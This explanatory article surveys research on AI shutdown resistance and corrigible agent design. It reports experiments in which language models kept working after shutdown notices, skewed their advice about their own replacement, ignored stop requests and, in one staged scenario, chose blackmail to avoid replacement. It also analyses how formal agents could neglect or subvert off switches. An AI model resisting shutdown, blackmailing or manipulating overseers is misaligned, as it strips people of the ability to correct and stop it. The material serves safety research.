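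Now the agent meets a new situation in which one option shuts it down and another leads to a state it can return to repeatedly. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of those two outcomes produces one that makes shutdown worse than carrying on, provided the agent cares enough about the future. Training gave no reason to expect one version over the other, so the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most one half. Each additional state of the same kind lowers it further.

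Thorstad rejects the assumption that all options are equally likely. A person who finds an unattended albino snake is not more likely to steal it just because there are many things one could do with a snake, since they apply what they have learned about other people's property. Thorstad argues that current models also learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases, so a model trained to respect some shutdown requests would probably respect others.

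This objection is persuasive against the mathematical result, since equal likelihood is a poor description of how language models behave. Researchers can measure how well obedience carries over from one setting to another, which is a separate question.

### Experiments on the models of 2025

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known test, which Thorstad calls the most comprehensive to date. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a notice that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

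The instructions in those runs told the models to complete the problems and gave them no reason to put shutdown first. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers told it that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted its current task, and to 2% when they told it that the instruction outranked all others.

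Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, then investigated why this happened, using a similar set-up and a stricter measure that counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs with the original instructions and in 84% when told beforehand to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. With the same wording, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. Compliance stayed at 100% when the instructions said that the model would be wiped and replaced.

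No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the result applies to one set of instructions. Schlatter's team used instructions with the same aim, but they did not always eliminate resistance. An operator writing instructions for a new task cannot tell in advance whether the wording will prevent resistance.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw large conclusions from the original experiment:

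- No model in it was about to cause serious harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the trouble came from one model, Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky.
- Clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the follow-up.

The first two points hold. The third is fair only for the runs in which the researchers had told the models to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable of the thirteen models resisted almost every time, so averaging their results with the others would hide the most important pattern. The fourth shows that developers can fix the problem in a known setting, but not that it won't arise in a new one.

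Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested a harsher scenario. Fortune (2025) describes the version that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Opus 4. The model worked for a fictional company and could read emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The designers left the model only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail.

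According to PC Gamer, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs, and more often in another variant. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, which steered it towards concluding that shutdown matters. The 84% figure therefore does not indicate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. The result does show that safety training had not ruled out a seriously harmful act when no alternatives remained. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour on the original blackmail tests.

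### Testing for bias without asking about it

A simpler method is to ask models whether they mind being shut down, as Ethan Perez and colleagues did with questionnaires in 2023. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises their findings, saying that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals and that more training on human feedback increased the stated preference for avoiding shutdown. But such answers are easy to train, and a model can learn to deny any wish to survive without changing how it acts.

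Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's advice about replacing an AI system depends on which system it is playing. They gave a model the benchmark scores of two AI systems, one already in use and one proposed as its replacement, and asked whether the company should switch. The model answered once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The scores were the same both times, so a model that weighs only the evidence should give the same recommendation. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model, in both roles, recommends the system it is playing.

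Suppose the replacement scores 1.5 points higher. A model that recommends "keep" whether or not it is the one facing replacement may be treating 1.5 points as too small a gain to justify the trouble of switching. A model counts towards the rate if it cites that trouble only when it is the one facing replacement.

Across 1,000 generated scenarios, 13 of 23 models had a bias rate above 40%. GPT-5.2 reached 61.3% and a fast version of Grok 4 reached 77.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%. Bias was greatest when the replacement was only slightly better, which left the most room to argue either way. More reasoning before the answer tended to reduce bias. The rate for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest.

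The researchers then had models judge two other systems from a neutral role. The choices models made as the replacement matched their neutral choices fairly well. The most biased models' choices as the system in use matched poorly, so the inconsistency came mainly from reluctance to accept replacement. The bias persisted when the system in use was more likely to produce insecure or malicious code. One Qwen model had a rate of 78.4% in that version, compared with 76.6% in the standard test.

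Instructions helped here too, though less completely than in the maths experiments. Telling that Qwen model to accept replacement cut its rate to 32.1%, and the same instruction cut the rate of a version that reasons before answering from 33.2% to 3.2%. The reasoning version's rate fell to 19.7% when the prompt merely mentioned that this was an evaluation. Low scores in general should therefore be treated with caution, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

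A low rate can also result from a model accepting replacement too readily. In tests with real benchmark results and the models' own names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including those with worse scores, in 51% to 100% of trials. That may be the safer error for shutdown purposes, but the model is still misjudging which system is better.

These rates measure recommendations in stylised scenarios where the prompt assigns the model a side. A model may argue for the system in use because it is playing its assigned role. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures models' choices but does not establish the motives behind them. The results are evidence that operators should not let a system advise on its own replacement, but much weaker evidence that the system would obstruct a decision someone else had made.

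### Results on the models of 2026

Biyani and colleagues ran the largest test of current models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. In the main runs, the model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the sender's signature. Postponing, refusing, and continuing with the task all counted as non-compliance.

The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix software bugs; Terminal-Bench 2, which contains command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and AI assistants. Each of the seven models was tested on 150 recordings, with six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption per recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The table shows the percentage of requests with which each model failed to comply. The last column comes from a smaller set of runs without signatures.

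| Model | SWE-bench, signature available | Terminal-Bench, signature available | SWE-chat, signature available | Terminal-Bench, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
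| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

When a signature was available, the leading American models almost always stopped. The tests differ too much to measure any improvement on the previous year's 88% to 95%, although the apparent improvement is large, especially for Grok. Schlatter's models were in the middle of a task that shutdown would cut short, and they could get around the shutdown mechanism. The models in the newer test only had to respond to a request, and the software blocked any commands they issued. The newer test supports the conclusion that current models usually obey a clear and verifiable request. Testing whether they would leave a vulnerable shutdown mechanism alone requires a different experiment.

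The last column shows how much the conditions matter. Fable 5 went from complying with every request to ignoring nearly a quarter of them when it could not check who had sent them. Distrust probably explains part of that, because Fable 5 also stopped for only one of the 32 fake requests planted in its data. In 77% of the non-compliant responses in the runs without signatures, the agent kept working without refusing or postponing, so an operator watching for an explicit refusal would have missed most of the non-compliance.

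Some models failed to stop even after confirming the signature, so distrust does not explain every case. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check. Combined with the overall rates, this means models did not comply with verified requests in about 0.9% of SWE-chat tests, 0.4% of Terminal-Bench tests and 0.2% of SWE-bench tests. These figures include some clerical errors. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time but selected the option to postpone.

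The results also show how well obedience carries over to new settings, the question left open by Thorstad's snake. It carried over well for most of the models, but Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench was about thirteen times its rate on SWE-bench. A developer who had tested Qwen only on software faults would have seen a failure rate below 1%.

There is less reason to worry that models recognised the SWE-chat tests as tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat tests, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, while both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. This evidence is indirect because the judges were not the models under test, but it makes it less likely that the SWE-chat rates are low only because the models behaved well when they knew they were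 being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk and finds no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. These are broad judgements by the company that sells the models, so they are weaker evidence about shutdown resistance than a measured rate of compliance with shutdown instructions.

### Finishing a task or valuing survival

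A model might resist shutdown because it is trying to finish its task or because it values its own survival. If the task is the reason, the model should comply once the task is finished or cancelled, or if its instructions put shutdown first. If the model values survival, these conditions should make little difference, and it should resist more if it expects to be permanently deleted.

The maths experiments support the explanation that models resist shutdown to finish their tasks. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda sent the shutdown instruction after the models had submitted their answers, all three models complied every time, even with the original, unclear instructions. The models still did not resist when told that they would be wiped. Schlatter's team reached a similar view in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

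The newer data fit as well. Among the six requests that Biyani and colleagues used, the one saying that the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three collections. A warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget produced the most on SWE-bench, even though it included an order to stop. Kimi K3 treated one such order as a deadline, responding, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

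The blackmail scenario is harder to explain this way. Lynch and colleagues found that the threat of replacement sometimes led to blackmail even without a conflict over the task, and that explicit instructions against such behaviour did not end it. A preference for survival would explain this, but so might the prompt, through its advice to think about long-term goals or a story so contrived that blackmail was the obvious next step. Potter and colleagues (2026) studied models that acted to preserve another model, which fits neither explanation neatly. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* cautions that a choice to avoid shutdown does not establish a motive or intention to survive, and the present evidence supports that caution.

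Evidence for the task explanation is consistent with instrumental convergence. The coffee robot also resists shutdown only because of its task, and agents in use nearly always have a task. The explanation matters mainly for the remedy. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, an operator can include an instruction that shutdown takes priority, as the follow-up to the maths experiment did. If training has given the model goals that persist from one task to the next, that instruction may be only one consideration among several.

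Biyani and colleagues tested only goals set in the prompt. They recommend repeating the tests on models deliberately trained to have harmful goals. Their tests also begin when the shutdown request arrives, so an agent that had manipulated its operator into never sending one would have scored as fully compliant.

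## Designing agents that accept being stopped

Clear instructions make most current models stop, but an operator has to find wording that works for each task. Some researchers have instead tried to design agents that gain nothing by resisting shutdown. Much of this work predates today's language models and uses small mathematical models of an agent and its off switch.

Soares and colleagues think the obvious approach, penalising an agent for tampering, is unsatisfactory because the agent still has something to gain by staying on. If its programmers penalise deception, for example, it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that their definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to search for such loopholes.

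Researchers have proposed several ways to design agents that accept being stopped. The four below differ in what they require of the agent and of the person operating the switch. Designing agents to seek shutdown is a separate idea, closer to the mechanisms that stop a system without an alarm.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed making shutdown worth exactly as much to the agent as carrying on. The agent has a normal score, U_N, for doing its job and a shutdown score, U_S, for stopping properly. It tries to maximize U_N until someone presses a shutdown button, and U_S afterwards.

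Combining the two scores without adjusting them fails because, by Thornley's first theorem, the agent tries to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button unless the scores balance. Balancing them once is not enough. If the agent later wins the lottery, it has more to gain by carrying on, so the scores no longer balance.

The solution is a correction term that the agent recalculates for each action *a* it might take before anyone presses the button:

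f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

E stands for the expected value. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(a).

Suppose again that carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2. The correction adds 8 to the value of shutting down, so both outcomes are worth 10, and the agent won't give up even a trivial amount of value to change the chance that the button is pressed. If carrying on becomes worth 50, the correction rises to 48.

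Soares and colleagues study this agent in a model where it acts once before the button can be pressed and once after. They prove that if someone presses the button, the agent then does whatever scores best on U_S, because its second action can't change the correction. They also prove that it chooses its first action exactly as an agent would if it followed U_N and believed nobody would press the button.

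Because of the second result, the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working, which is the design's main problem. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey a stop command takes a little extra effort. In the invented figures below, that effort reduces utility by 0.01, while machines that ignore a stop command would be a disaster according to U_S.

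| | Machines obey a stop | Machines ignore a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown score before correction | 2 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 7.99 | 1,010 |
| Shutdown score after correction | 9.99 | 10 |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the disaster, so the agent leaves out the stop command to save 0.01. It would do the same when building a successor or rewriting its own code.

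The agent can also gain by getting the button pressed when things go badly. Suppose U_N gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. If the agent couldn't reach the button, it might do harm after bad luck to provoke someone into pressing it.

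Soares and colleagues think an agent might avoid the coin problem by considering what its actions cause instead of what an unpressed button would indicate. They consider the machinery problem harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids that problem, but his agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and can take bad gambles.

An agent designed with utility indifference stops whether or not the person who pressed the button had a good reason. Someone still has to define a safe state in advance, and parts of the agent could keep running for days if reaching that state meant dismantling a half-finished building. The agent also has no reason to help the person decide when to press the button, because it plans as if nobody ever will.

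### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn the wrong behaviour from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Armstrong and Google DeepMind's Laurent Orseau studied how to make an agent learn the behaviour it would have learned if nobody had ever interrupted it.

Suppose a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors, which earns 6, or fetch boxes from outside, which earns 10. On half its trips outside it starts to rain, and a worker overrides the robot and brings it in, so it earns nothing. The worker doesn't mean to teach the robot that going outside is a mistake. Whether it draws that conclusion depends on how its learning algorithm values a step:

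- Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action
- SARSA: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is close to 1, SARSA assigns going outside a value of about 5, half of the full 10, because half the trips end in an interruption. This is less than the 6 for staying indoors, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning assigns going outside a value of about 10, because fetching a box is still the best action available there, so the robot keeps going out.

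Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change to SARSA gives it the same property. They extended the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that the guarantee requires a limit on how often interruptions occur. The agent needs enough uninterrupted experience to learn the task.

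When there are several agents, one may learn from interruptions to another. For example, if the passenger in one self-driving car often brakes, the car behind could learn to avoid it, even if nobody has ever interrupted the car behind. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and colleagues, gives conditions that prevent this when each agent can observe the others' actions. The conditions are not sufficient for agents that observe only their own actions, but those agents can be made safe if they detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

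Safe interruptibility does not require the person interrupting the agent to have good judgement, and even random interruptions are acceptable within the theory's limits, but the override must work every time. The theory covers only what an agent learns from interruptions, so it does not rule out an agent foreseeing one and planning around it. Q-learning is safely interruptible partly because its estimates assume that it will always take the best next action, so it cannot represent the possibility that someone will stop it. An agent that understands its situation well enough to run a warehouse would probably know that a worker might stop it.

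The result also transfers poorly to current language models. Developers often train them with methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learn from the rewards that followed the model's own actions and are in this respect closer to SARSA. Discarding interrupted runs from the training data would help, but it wouldn't remove the bias completely, because runs in which a model avoided an interruption and finished its task would stay in the data and earn a reward.

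### The off-switch game

Utility indifference and safe interruptibility both try to neutralise a stop's effect on the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, instead treat a stop as information about what people want. In their game, a robot is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

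Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 4 more than acting at once.

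Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Good actions go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring to the person has a higher expected value than the 2 from acting at once only if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. The robot's own best guess, that the action is good, is wrong 40% of the time. When a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the robot therefore defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would.

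As the robot becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer human mistakes.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 5% of the time | Robot defers if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right would bypass a person whose judgment is right 95% of the time. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but dangerous if the robot is overconfident, because that is when the person most needs the off switch.

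Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They model a person who makes mistakes as more likely to err when less is at stake. The person allows an action of value U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. If β = 5, the person misjudges an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and one worth 1 about 45% of the time.

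When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of permission rises with the action's value, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's choices reflect what the action is worth. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. A robot that treats the person's decisions as random never does better by waiting than by choosing for itself.

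This design therefore depends much more than the previous two on who is at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a large red off switch. A company could not easily make the car defer to every adult and no toddler, because the car defers based on its estimate of the person's competence. It could also misjudge an adult.

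Their robot has only one chance to act, and it can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. They acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth adds that an agent might not value learning in the way the argument requires, or might doubt that the person's choice would reveal what they actually prefer.

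### When the overseer cannot see everything

The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They find that even an agent helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid giving that person the chance to stop it.

An invented case shows why. An agent wants to install one of two software updates on a machine. Only the agent knows which update it is, and only the overseer knows whether the machine is new or old. All four combinations are equally likely, with these values:

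| | New machine | Old machine |
|---|---|---|
| Update A | +6 | −2 |
| Update B | −6 | +6 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the overseer can't tell which update it is asking about. Allowing the update is worth an average of 0 on a new machine and 2 on an old one, so always waiting averages 1. The agent does better if it installs update A immediately and asks only about update B. The overseer then knows that any request is about B and allows it only on old machines. Update A averages 2 and update B averages 3, for an overall average of 2.5.

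This is the best the agent and overseer can do without communicating. But the agent installs update A without permission, and on old machines this causes harm that the overseer could have prevented. The agent could solve the problem here by telling the overseer which update is waiting. In general, though, Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make an agent defer less.

### When the agent's goal contains a mistake

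The guarantee in the off-switch game depends on the robot correctly representing its uncertainty about what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can break this guarantee. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the game and describes how a machine can learn a person's goals from their behaviour.

In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent has the correct reward function in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a sign error makes it score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty agent always scores the risky action above the safe one, so nothing the person recommends can change its choice. This produces the −50 outcome in 5% of all cases. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 2.5, which is more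 than the best possible outcome is worth.

An off switch that the agent may choose to ignore doesn't help. The faulty agent already believes it knows that carrying on is good, so it treats the order to stop as irrelevant. Carey then considers several remedies:

- If the agent's code forces it to obey a shutdown order, the person can recommend the safe action and stop any agent that takes the risky one. The average result rises to 0.9.
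- If the agent can avoid the situations where the switch works, the faulty version does so, and the average loss returns.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty agent stop, but the correctly programmed agent also stops and does no useful work.
- A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the switch costs the agent something. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts.

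If the agent is exactly indifferent in every situation, its choice is undefined. Letting the person break ties would solve this, but the person would then make nearly every decision that could affect shutdown, which removes most of the reason for having an autonomous agent.

The examples prove that these failures are possible but don't show that they are common, and Carey chose the 10% error rate for illustration. However, OpenAI researchers reported a real sign error in 2019, when they were training the language model GPT-2 on human preferences. A change to their code had reversed the reward, so the model learned to write the text that people had rated worst. The team was asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

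Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism is meant for when every other safeguard has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible. Relying on one small module that engineers can check would be better than relying on the agent's entire model of human values. This is a strong argument against using the off-switch game as the only protection. The game is still useful for ordinary work, where an agent that asks about doubtful actions will need to be stopped less often.

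Aran Nayebi takes a different approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which gives the agent five separate objectives in order of priority:

1. Defer to people.
2. Keep the off switch available to them.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible side effects.
5. Do the assigned task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failing at a higher objective. The reward for the task also has an upper limit. If completing a task adds at most 1 to the agent's score and ignoring a stop order subtracts 10, the agent scores lower by ignoring the order, even if it then completes the task perfectly. Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives behaves corrigibly in a single round of the partially observed game. For agents that take many steps and create other agents, he proves a limit on the probability of a violation that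 depends on how accurately the agent has learned each objective.

Because deference comes first, the agent doesn't have to trust the person's judgement. This removes the main weakness of the original game, but the agent will obey even a confused operator or someone who has stolen the operator's login. Carey's objection still applies in part, since developers could make a sign error in the deference objective. Nayebi's guarantee covers small errors in what the agent learns. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules, though it is possible to check its behaviour over a limited period.

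### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's theorems about agents that interfere with their shutdown button rely on the agent being able to rank any two prospects. He proposes dropping that assumption and designing agents that have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent.

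Having no preference is different from valuing two things equally. Someone who values two envelopes of cash equally will choose one if it gains an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between careers as an accountant and a clown probably won't decide because one of them pays a dollar more. A POST agent comparing lives of different lengths is like the second person, except that no improvement, however large, gives it a preference. It prefers a long life with four coins to a long life with two, but has no preference between a short life with two coins and a long one with four, or with four thousand.

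An agent counts as preferring one option if it reliably chooses it, and as having no preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. A POST agent choosing between a guaranteed early shutdown and a guaranteed late one picks at random, then does as well as it can in the time before that shutdown.

Real choices usually change only the probability of an early shutdown. Thornley compares leaving the shutdown button alone with blocking it. An agent that leaves the button alone earns 1 before an early shutdown or 3 before a late one. Blocking the button takes effort, so an agent that blocks it earns 0 before an early shutdown or 2 before a late one. Suppose the chance of an early shutdown is 90% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if the agent blocks it.

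| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A POST agent that also meets some further conditions compares the options one length at a time. It leaves the button alone because that is better for both a short life and a long one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting rule Neutrality+. When two options both leave some chance of each possible length, the agent chooses the one with the higher total value across lengths and ignores how likely each length is. Here the totals are 1 + 3 = 4 for leaving the button alone and 0 + 2 = 2 for blocking it.

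Such an agent never gives anything up to change when it shuts down. People therefore have to make sure that tampering always requires the agent to give something up. In the table this is effort, and even a small amount would be enough. If the agent lost nothing by blocking the button, it would have no reason not to block it.

Unlike the off-switch game, this design doesn't depend on the agent's other goals being correct, which is an important advantage. An agent whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have no reason to give anything up to run longer. Thornley also argues that POST would be easier to train than full agreement with human values, partly because developers can measure how long a run lasts much more easily than whether the agent did what they wanted. The person at the switch doesn't have to be wise, and the agent doesn't have to trust them, but they do have to notice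 when it is misbehaving and press the button.

### How researchers train such agents

The training method, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), pays an agent less for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. Each agent goes through the same situation several times but cannot remember which length it chose before. The reward for collecting a coin is:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

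Here *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a life of the chosen length, *i* is the number of the current attempt, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen that length, and *k* is the number of lengths available. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, the agent can choose a long or a short life, and it chose the long one on its first two attempts. If it collects everything available on the third, another long life earns a reward of 0.9 and a short one earns 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. An agent with a memory could alternate between the two, but one without a memory does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as possible either way. An earlier proof shows that any agent with the highest expected reward behaves like this.

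In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues first tested the method on simple agents that collected coins on a grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown, so the agent could choose between shorter and longer runs. The researchers measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent chooses each length equally often, and usefulness, the share of available coins it collects given the length it has chosen. The agents scored about 0.75 on both. On the new grids they were 11% to 18% more useful than agents trained in the ordinary way, possibly because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

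A later version, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts and tested them on new kinds of task. In a separate test of 500 prompts, the models could delay shutdown by accepting a lower score for each possible shutdown time. Delaying always raised the overall expected score, so an ordinary score-maximiser would delay and a neutral agent would not.

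| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (maximum 1) | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness (maximum 1) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average probability of delaying shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which delaying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The last two rows matter most for shutdown because they test kinds of choices that the training did not include. A fully neutral agent would never choose to delay shutdown, and after training, delaying was almost never the models' most likely answer. But Qwen still gave it an average probability of nearly 30%, so it would delay shutdown on about three prompts in ten if it sampled its answers from its probabilities, as language models often do.

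The researchers also checked whether the models had learned the intended rule, and Qwen mostly had. It tended to delay shutdown when this improved its score for every length, was nearly indifferent when delay didn't affect its score, and tended not to delay when doing so lowered its score. Llama was reluctant to delay even when it would have scored better for every length. That error is fairly safe, but it suggests that Llama had learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to keep it running. It did so 91% of the time before training and 47% after.

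These results are encouraging for a method that needs only a change to the reward, but the tests were very different from real use. The models chose from a short list that stated the consequences of each option. An agent working on a company's servers would have to determine which actions affect its shutdown, possibly during a task that lasts for hours. The tested models are also much smaller than the leading ones.

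POST does not ensure that an agent's subagents will accept shutdown. Replying to a reader of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of its authors concedes that a POST agent would create subagents if doing so looked good enough for each possible length of its life. He or she adds that exact copies would inherit the agent's neutrality, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. The first point doesn't cover an agent that uses another company's model for part of its work. The second relies on someone watching, and an agent might still hide its activity for a reason unrelated to shutdown.

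### The safety tax

Thorstad argues that efforts to solve the shutdown problem have produced designs with a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. He argues this in detail only for POST agents.

He compares such an agent to someone who reasons badly about taxes. The person thinks they will either go to jail for not paying or stay free, and that in either case they would be better off having kept the money, so they decide not to pay. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A POST agent similarly does its best for each length of time it might run, and ignores that it could make a longer and more productive run more likely.

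Suppose an agent can collect two coins if it shuts down early, or four if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects four. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time and averages three. If delaying shutdown yields 100 coins instead of four, the neutral agent averages 51. Thorstad points out that the neutral agent's loss can grow without limit as the later shutdown becomes more valuable. But with only two possible shutdown times, the loss cannot exceed half of what the ordinary agent collects. With ten equally likely times, it could reach nine-tenths.

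The reported usefulness scores don't resolve this objection, because Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness separately for each length, so an agent that passes up 98 extra coins can still score a perfect 1. They acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they don't use it because an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer lives, the preference they are trying to remove. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports a small "training tax", but this covers only how much training the grid agents needed, not the value of the work they gave up.

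A better reply is that the coin examples exaggerate the loss in ordinary use. Few real actions guarantee a particular length of life, so an agent that follows Neutrality+ would rarely need to choose at random. Cullen and colleagues compare it to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. That person would still save for retirement, and the agent would still spend a day writing a tool that saves a week. But they would see no point in wearing a seat belt to avoid being killed, and the agent would likewise give up nothing for a precaution whose only benefit was to keep it running.

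That could be a serious loss for a robot that has to recharge its battery or a program that has to renew its server rental. How serious depends largely on what counts as shutdown. Thornley earlier defined an agent's lifespan by when someone presses the shutdown button. Under that definition, an agent could still care about running out of power if its training taught it to treat a flat battery differently from a pressed button.

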